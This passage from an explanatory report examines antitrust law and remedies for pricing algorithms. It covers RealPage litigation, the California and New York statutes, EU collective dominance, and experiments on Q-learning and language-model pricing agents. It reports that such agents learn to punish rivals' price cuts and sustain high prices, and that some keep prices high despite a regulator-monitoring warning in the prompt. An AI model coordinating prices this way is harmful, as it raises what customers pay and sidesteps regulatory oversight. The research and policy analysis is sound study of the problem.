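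Other cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but could not bring claims on behalf of their residents, because settlements with private plaintiffs had already covered those claims. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District's separate case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Settlements don't produce precedent, so even a large one would leave open how section 1 applies to software that learns.

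California and New York have passed laws on pricing algorithms. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) applies to all industries and took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits using or distributing a *common pricing algorithm* as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. An algorithm is common if two or more persons use it and it uses competitor data, which can be public, to influence a price. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

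California's definition of a common pricing algorithm covers "any methodology", so two firms that separately apply Q-learning to each other's prices could arguably be using one. That would be a very broad reading of "common", and a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* says that firms' own proprietary tools remain unaffected. Even if a court accepted that reading, the plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy.

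The California law also prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing another person to adopt a price it recommends, even if there is no conspiracy. The law doesn't define coercion. The rule seems better suited to a software company that forces its customers to follow its recommendations than to a price war, although a price war also puts pressure on a rival. If the rule covered every price cut that made a rival regret undercutting, it would also cover much ordinary competition.

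New York's law applies only to residential rents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2025, and it took effect that December, as Multifamily Dive reports. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), software performs a *coordinating function* if it does all of the following:

- It collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers that don't belong to the same business.
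- It processes this information by computer.
- It recommends rents or other lease terms.

The law treats knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the basis of such recommendations as an unlawful agreement, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that landlords agreed with each other. The law also isn't limited to confidential data, so it could be read to cover a landlord's own program that collects several rivals' advertised rents and learns how to respond to them. But collecting information "from" owners could also mean that the owners supply it, as RealPage's customers do. The statute places these rules under a heading about agreements not to compete, which favours this narrower reading. Even so, of the US laws covered here, this one comes closest to reaching conduct that pricing programs learn separately.

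New York's rent software law may not survive in its current form. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law restricts free speech. A federal judge in Manhattan later granted a preliminary injunction, finding the company "marginally" likely to succeed, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The order stops the state's attorney general from enforcing part of the law. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the state has asked the court to reconsider and that RealPage opposes the request.

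### The EU's other route

A second EU rule, Article 102, doesn't depend on agreement. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, confirm that this *collective dominance* can arise from tacit coordination alone. They add that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

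The Commission looks at four factors, and it discusses algorithms under the first two:

| Factor | How it would apply to Q-learning agents |
|---|---|
| The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate | Agents often settle on stable high prices, though not always the same price |
| Each can see whether the others are keeping to it | Each agent sees its rival's last price |
| A credible deterrent makes deviating unattractive | The disputed question of whether retaliation works as punishment |
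| Competitors and customers outside the group can't undermine it | The simulations mostly leave out entry and powerful buyers |

On the first factor, the European Commission says that shared algorithms from online platforms or other third parties may help firms to coordinate even when they differ in ways that would normally make this difficult. On the second, it says more generally that artificial intelligence and algorithms may make rivals' behaviour easier to observe. This part of the guidelines does not require the firms to use the same program, so two separately trained agents could in principle meet all four conditions.

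The deterrence factor comes close to the definition of punishment used here. Each firm must have a reason not to deviate, such as knowing that a competitive move would provoke similar moves from its rivals and bring it no benefit. The European Commission doesn't require proof of a threat or of actual retaliation, which matters because prices show no retaliation when the prospect of punishment deters firms from deviating. An authority might therefore have to rely on tests of the software. Expecting a return to normal competition can also be enough to deter deviation, as it is under the grim trigger.

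The evidence on Q-learning agents would be open to dispute. One-round price cuts usually lose money, which suggests a working deterrent, but cleverer deviations are often profitable. The guidelines also refer to what firms know, and a manager may not know what the firm's agent has learned. They don't specify whether the agent's learned response can count as the firm's awareness. Agents that keep prices high without any deterrent, such as those whose estimates have become coupled, would probably not meet this part of the test.

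Evidence of punishment can have opposite effects under the two systems. In a section 1 case, it can help the firms by explaining high prices without an agreement. Under Article 102, it helps the authority show collective dominance.

Collective dominance isn't illegal by itself, however. The authority must also prove an abuse, and the guidelines cover only *exclusionary* abuses, in which dominant firms shut out competitors. A price war that drove out a new entrant might qualify, but one that ends with both firms back at the high price excludes nobody. To challenge the high price, the authority would have to show that it was unfair or excessive. The guidelines' section on dominance is relevant to such cases too, but the other sections don't explain how to judge them. The European Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination. The guidelines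 may influence national courts and authorities but don't bind them.

### Is there a gap?

People who think existing law is sufficient mostly have shared software in mind. Economic Liberties' *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026), an advocacy group's press release, argues that firms shouldn't be able to use algorithms to do what would be illegal for their executives to do. The Atlantic City ruling supports this view because the court applied ordinary conspiracy law to a new kind of intermediary. California's law also fits this view. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) says an earlier version of the bill "clarifies" the existing ban on price fixing, and Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the final law may not prohibit anything that was previously legal.

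The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, sees a gap even for shared pricing software. It warned that the *Gibson* ruling would exempt such software from antitrust scrutiny despite expert agreement that it can raise prices. The Third Circuit's decision eases that concern where the software pools confidential data, but less so where it uses only public prices.

US federal law does seem to have a gap for separately learned punishment. Harrington argued in the 2019 paper cited earlier that section 1 doesn't reach programs that learn to collude without human involvement. Nothing in the two appeals court rulings contradicts this, and the Third Circuit said it didn't disagree with researchers who warn that existing antitrust law may not be fully equipped for future technology.

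Whether lawmakers should close the gap is less clear. Customers pay the same with or without an agreement, and Turner's objection is weaker when software sets the prices, since a court could order a firm to change a feature of its program without ordering it to price irrationally. But retaliation can look very much like competition, as it did after the forced price cut in the 2020 Q-learning study, and a rule that penalised firms for such responses could discourage them from cutting prices at all. The International Center for Law & Economics raised a similar concern in the Atlantic City case when it asked whether petrol stations that put the same pricing formula into a spreadsheet would be breaking the law. The court accepted the need for caution.

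Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act might fill part of the gap, because it prohibits unfair methods of competition without requiring an agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court overturned a Commission order against makers of petrol additives that had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The court required at least some evidence that the firms had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked an independent business reason. A firm that had told its agent only to maximise profit could claim such a reason. Its position would be weaker if it had tested the agent, found that it punished rivals for cutting prices, and deployed it because of that.

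## Which remedies would work?

A remedy for high prices has to remove whatever keeps them high. If punishment keeps them high, stopping agents from retaliating or protecting a firm that cuts its price may be enough. If agents charge high prices because they never learned that undercutting pays, there is no retaliation to stop, and the remedy has to change their profits or what they learn.

| Remedy | Effect on punishment | Effect on high prices without punishment |
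|---|---|---|
| Ban algorithms that punish price cuts | Removes retaliation | None on agents that ignore their rivals |
| Penalise agents in training for reacting to cuts | Discourages retaliation | None from the penalty itself |
| Show buyers the cheaper sellers | Raises the gain from a cut and can shield the firm that made it | Lowers prices if agents discover the larger gain |
| Limit how often prices change | Delays retaliation | Removes the advantage of reacting fast |
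| Replace agents that trained together | Breaks up learned responses | Also breaks up other coordination, until agents relearn it |
| Charge damages that grow with the overcharge | Lowers the profit that punishment protects | Makes high prices less profitable whatever the cause |

### Banning some pricing algorithms

Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain properties, even if no firms agreed to use them. The difficulty is choosing the properties. Harrington would judge a ban by how much more often it catches colluding algorithms than competing ones:

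$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{banned} \mid \text{collusive})}{\Pr(\text{banned} \mid \text{competitive})}$$

Suppose a ban on any response to a rival's past prices caught 95 percent of colluding algorithms and 50 percent of competing ones. Its ratio would be only 1.9. A narrower ban that caught 60 and 5 percent would have a ratio of 12, but two in five colluding algorithms would escape it. (These numbers are invented.)

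Harrington thinks a ban with a high ratio may exist. Pricing software helps firms estimate demand, find the most profitable price, adjust quickly and tailor prices to customers, and none of this requires influencing what rivals charge next.

Ordinary price matching is hard to distinguish from a punishment strategy. A shop that always copies its rival's last price is playing tit-for-tat, which can sustain high prices. A tester who feeds different rival prices to the shop's program would get the same responses whether the shop wanted to reassure customers or to deter price cuts. An authority could ban only responses harsher than the most profitable one-round reply, but that rule would have allowed the rival's response in the 2020 forced-cut test, because its new price was almost exactly that reply.

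Harrington proposes using experiments to find better properties to prohibit. Researchers would train agents in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive. They would then prohibit those properties and retrain the agents to see whether prices fall. Once the rule was clear, firms could also test their own agents regularly.

The *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar and eight other Democrats introduced in January 2025, would ban pricing algorithms that use or have trained on competitors' non-public data. If several competitors used such an algorithm, courts would presume an agreement among them. Penalties would start at $10,000 a day or equal the total price of everything the firm sold using the algorithm. LegiScan's entry for the bill (2025) lists no action after its referral to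 the Judiciary Committee in January 2025.

The ban wouldn't reach two Q-learning agents that see only public prices, but the bill's reporting duty covers any pricing algorithm. On request, a firm would have 30 days to explain how its algorithm sets prices and what data it learned from, and a senior officer would have to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. But a firm could describe Q-learning accurately without knowing how its agent responds to a price cut, and the bill doesn't require firms to test for this. Firms with annual revenue of at least $5 million would also have to tell customers when an algorithm sets or recommends a price. This disclosure would burden many firms that price competitively, and it wouldn't change what the algorithm does.

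Even a fully effective ban on punishment would leave some high prices in place. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market, and that antitrust law can't solve this because the firms haven't colluded.

### Training agents not to retaliate

A method called CURB comes close to the last step of Harrington's research programme. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, start from the fact that an agent which punishes must price differently after a rival's cut than at other times. They change the agent's training as follows:

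1. The program keeps a record of the last 500 rounds and labels a rival's price as a cut if it was below the median.
2. It compares how often the agent charged each price $p$ right after a cut, $f_{\text{cut}}(p)$, and after other prices, $f_{\text{other}}(p)$. The difference is $D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_p |f_{\text{cut}}(p) - f_{\text{other}}(p)|$, which runs from 0 (no reaction) to 1 (entirely different prices).
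3. Before updating the agent's table, it subtracts $\lambda D$ from the agent's profit, on a scale where the monopoly profit is 1.
4. Every 100 rounds, it adds five invented experiences in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival keeps its price high.

For example, suppose an agent charges 1.54 in 80 percent of the rounds after a cut and in 10 percent of other rounds, and otherwise charges 1.78. Then $D$ is 0.7, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ the agent loses 14 percent of the monopoly profit every round.

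Sivachandran and Paleja trained agents in the standard two-firm market, with 20 runs for each setting. The average profit gain (they call it a collusion index) fell from 88 percent to less than 1 percent with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$. A penalty of 0.05 had almost no effect. With three firms, it took a penalty of 0.5 to bring profits close to the Nash level. CURB also worked when firms chose quantities, and it substantially reduced profits when neural networks replaced the tables.

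Each part did much less on its own. The penalty alone lowered profits only partly at $\lambda = 0.2$, and the invented experiences alone left them near their original level. In another test, with the penalty alone at 0.5, an agent no longer responded when its rival cut its price. These results suggest that retaliation helps to keep prices high, but removing it isn't always enough to lower them. The researchers note that two agents could stop reacting to each other and both stay at the monopoly price. The invented experiences address this by teaching an agent that undercutting is profitable.

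Sivachandran and Paleja also present a theorem that a large enough penalty rules out any equilibrium in which punishment sustains high prices. Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem, which requires $\lambda$ to be at least about 1 on their profit scale, twice the largest value they tested, and has a gap in its proof. For a fixed policy, the penalty is the same whatever price the agent charges, so it lowers every Q-value equally and leaves the agent's preferred prices unchanged. The researchers acknowledge this in the proof, but then assume that Q-learning would find a different policy with a lower penalty. In the simulations, the penalty changes with the 500-round record. It may work by lowering the recorded values of the prices the agents are using, which makes other prices look better.

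CURB would also discourage normal competition. A firm that loses customers to a cheaper rival usually has good reason to cut its price, and two firms whose shared costs fall will often cut their prices one after the other. CURB would penalize both as retaliation. Costs and demand never changed in the simulations. Every simulated firm also used CURB, so the results don't show what happens to a firm that adopts it alone. Firms would be unlikely to adopt it voluntarily, since it removes nearly all of the extra profit.

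### Rewarding the firm that cuts its price

Online platforms can change how much a seller earns from a price cut without altering the seller's software. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) first studied a simple rule in which the platform shows some or all buyers only the cheapest seller. By the demand formula, if both sellers charge 1.78 and one cuts to 1.74, its profit normally rises from 0.32 to 0.34. If every buyer sees only the cheaper seller, its expected profit rises from 0.28 to 0.55. An agent could discover a gain this large by accident, even if the threat of punishment wasn't what had kept its price high.

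Showing every buyer only one seller had a surprisingly small effect on Q-learning agents. In the standard market, it lowered prices by 7 percent, from an average of 1.682, but left buyers about 7 percent worse off because they could no longer choose between two different products. When the products were much more alike, prices fell by 8 percent and buyers were 35 percent better off. Johnson and colleagues repeated the comparison for 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with 70 percent of buyers steered to one seller. Buyers gained in 13 percent of combinations in the standard market and in 83 percent when the products were more alike.

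A second rule protects the firm that cuts its price. The platform shows a single seller, which keeps its place in the next round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This makes it harder for rivals to retaliate. In theory, if the margin is large enough, firms can't sustain any price above cost, however patient they are. Two colluding sellers split the monopoly profit, so either would rather undercut the other if it could then keep more than half of that profit indefinitely.

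Q-learning agents responded strongly to this rule, and buyers' gains sometimes exceeded 75 percent. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) explain that such rules stop algorithms from taking turns serving buyers and splitting the profits. But they add that large gains may require a platform to treat sellers unequally.

Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, objects that comparing raw prices favours sellers with lower costs, and that the favoured seller may be unable to serve most of the market. Banerjee instead proposes an *order book*, in which an operator collects promises from buyers to purchase at a low price for several rounds, then offers these orders to any seller willing to accept that price. The seller keeps the orders even if a price war follows.

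Banerjee tested this in the standard market with deep Q-networks that summarised the last eight rounds of prices. The orders covered half of demand for five rounds, at a price at least 0.24 below the recent average. The average price was 1.565 across 100 pairs of agents trained with the order book and 1.646 across 100 pairs trained without it. The order book therefore closed 47 percent of the gap between the average price without it and the Nash price. When one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 1.2, it closed 36 percent.

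In a forced-deviation test, a seller that cut its price enough to win the orders lost 0.25 in discounted profit without the order book and gained 0.57 with it. Protection from punishment, which is Banerjee's explanation, can't fully explain this gain. Protection alone could only have reduced the later loss to zero, but the seller earned 0.41 more in later rounds than it would have by not cutting. At a price of 1.56, the orders themselves bring in 0.28 per round, more than a firm's entire profit at the Nash price. The order book therefore works partly by rewarding price cuts, which should help even without punishment.

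It isn't clear that Banerjee's agents punished each other severely to begin with. After a rival cut its price by 0.24 and kept it there for five rounds, an agent's price was only 0.074 lower. Starting from the average of 1.646, the agent would then charge about 1.57, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would go down to about 1.45. (Unlike the tabular Q-learning agents, these agents followed price rises upwards.)

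The order book has drawbacks too. Buyers can't switch sellers for a while, and a seller could lose money if its costs rose before the orders ended. Banerjee suggests tying the price to a public cost index and sees petrol and generic medicines as suitable markets.

### Slower prices and new partners

Limiting how often firms may change their prices would delay retaliation, so a firm that undercut its rival could keep the extra customers for longer. But in the standard market, with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, firms would have to keep each price for about 19 rounds before grim-trigger punishment could no longer sustain the monopoly price. That would be about 19 years if firms discount future profits only because of an interest rate of 5 percent a year.

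A limit could still help in other ways. If all firms had to set their prices at the same time, none could gain from reacting faster than its rivals, which would remove one cause of high prices that doesn't depend on punishment. Learning would also become impractically slow unless firms trained their agents in a simulation, since the main 2020 experiment would take more than 4,000 years at one price a day. But firms would be slower to pass on lower costs or clear unsold stock.

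Breaking up trained pairs would disrupt coordination whether or not it depends on punishment. An authority could make petrol stations replace or reset their agents, since it can't give the stations new neighbours. The rematching tests suggest that prices would fall sharply at first. If the new agents kept learning, however, most of the profit would return within tens of thousands of rounds. An agent that sets one price an hour plays only 8,760 rounds a year, so annual replacement might keep interrupting its recovery. One that sets a price every minute would have more than 500,000 rounds to recover.

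Firms could also choose agents that adapt faster, like those in Luo and colleagues' simulations. Making agents train with many partners from the start might work better, since this mostly prevented cooperation in Kasberger and colleagues' experiment. Replacing agents would harm even competitive firms, because they would lose what their agents had learned about customers.

### Warnings and damages for language models

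A language-model agent may coordinate without any training in the market, so changing its training partner would do little. Garra tested three other remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the standard market, with seven runs of 300 rounds for each prompt. Prompt P1 warns against undermining profitability, and P2 mentions undercutting.

| Remedy | Average price, P1 | Collusion index, P1 | P1 runs above the Nash price | Average price, P2 |
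|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 |
| Damages that grow with the overcharge | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 |

The warning told agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. It is easy to add, but prices in most P1 runs stayed above the competitive level. P2 agents were already charging less than the Nash price, and their average price was slightly higher with the warning. A firm could also delete the warning or word the rest of the prompt to counteract it.

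In each round, the program deducted damages from the agents' reported profits. A firm's overcharge was the amount by which its price exceeded the Nash price, multiplied by its sales. The program added 15 percent of this to a running total that otherwise shrank by a tenth each round. The damages were this total multiplied by an estimated chance of detection, which increased when prices stayed high or rose.

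By these formulas, two firms that stayed at 1.73 would eventually lose about a sixth of their profit but still earn more than at the Nash price. At the monopoly price, they would lose nearly half and earn less than under competition. So the damages alone would not have forced two well-coordinated firms down to the agents' average price of 1.508. The agents didn't know the formulas, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator.

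Garra tested damages rather than fixed fines, following a 2005 model by Harrington in which fixed fines alone have no effect on the price a cartel eventually charges. Damages make each further price increase more expensive for the cartel. A fine that is the same at prices of 1.60 and 1.90 gives it no reason to choose 1.60, though a large enough fine could still stop firms from forming the cartel.

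The remedies may not have worked by reducing the fear of price wars. Garra counted 1,610 sentences about price wars in runs without a remedy, 503 with the warning and 670 with damages, but the first count appears to cover 42 runs and the others 14 each. That would make the averages about 38, 36 and 48 sentences per run. Only the third seller clearly reduced the average, to about 11.

Damages based on the overcharge can apply to high prices whatever their cause, but an authority has to know the Nash price to calculate the damages. If it set that benchmark too low, it would penalise firms whose costs had risen or whose products had improved.

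The third seller charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in every round. Its presence lowered the Nash price for the other two to about 1.39, so some of the price drop came from ordinary competition. But the agents charged even less than the new Nash price, which Garra warns may be excessive. To copy this remedy, an authority would need a real firm willing to enter the market and keep its prices low.
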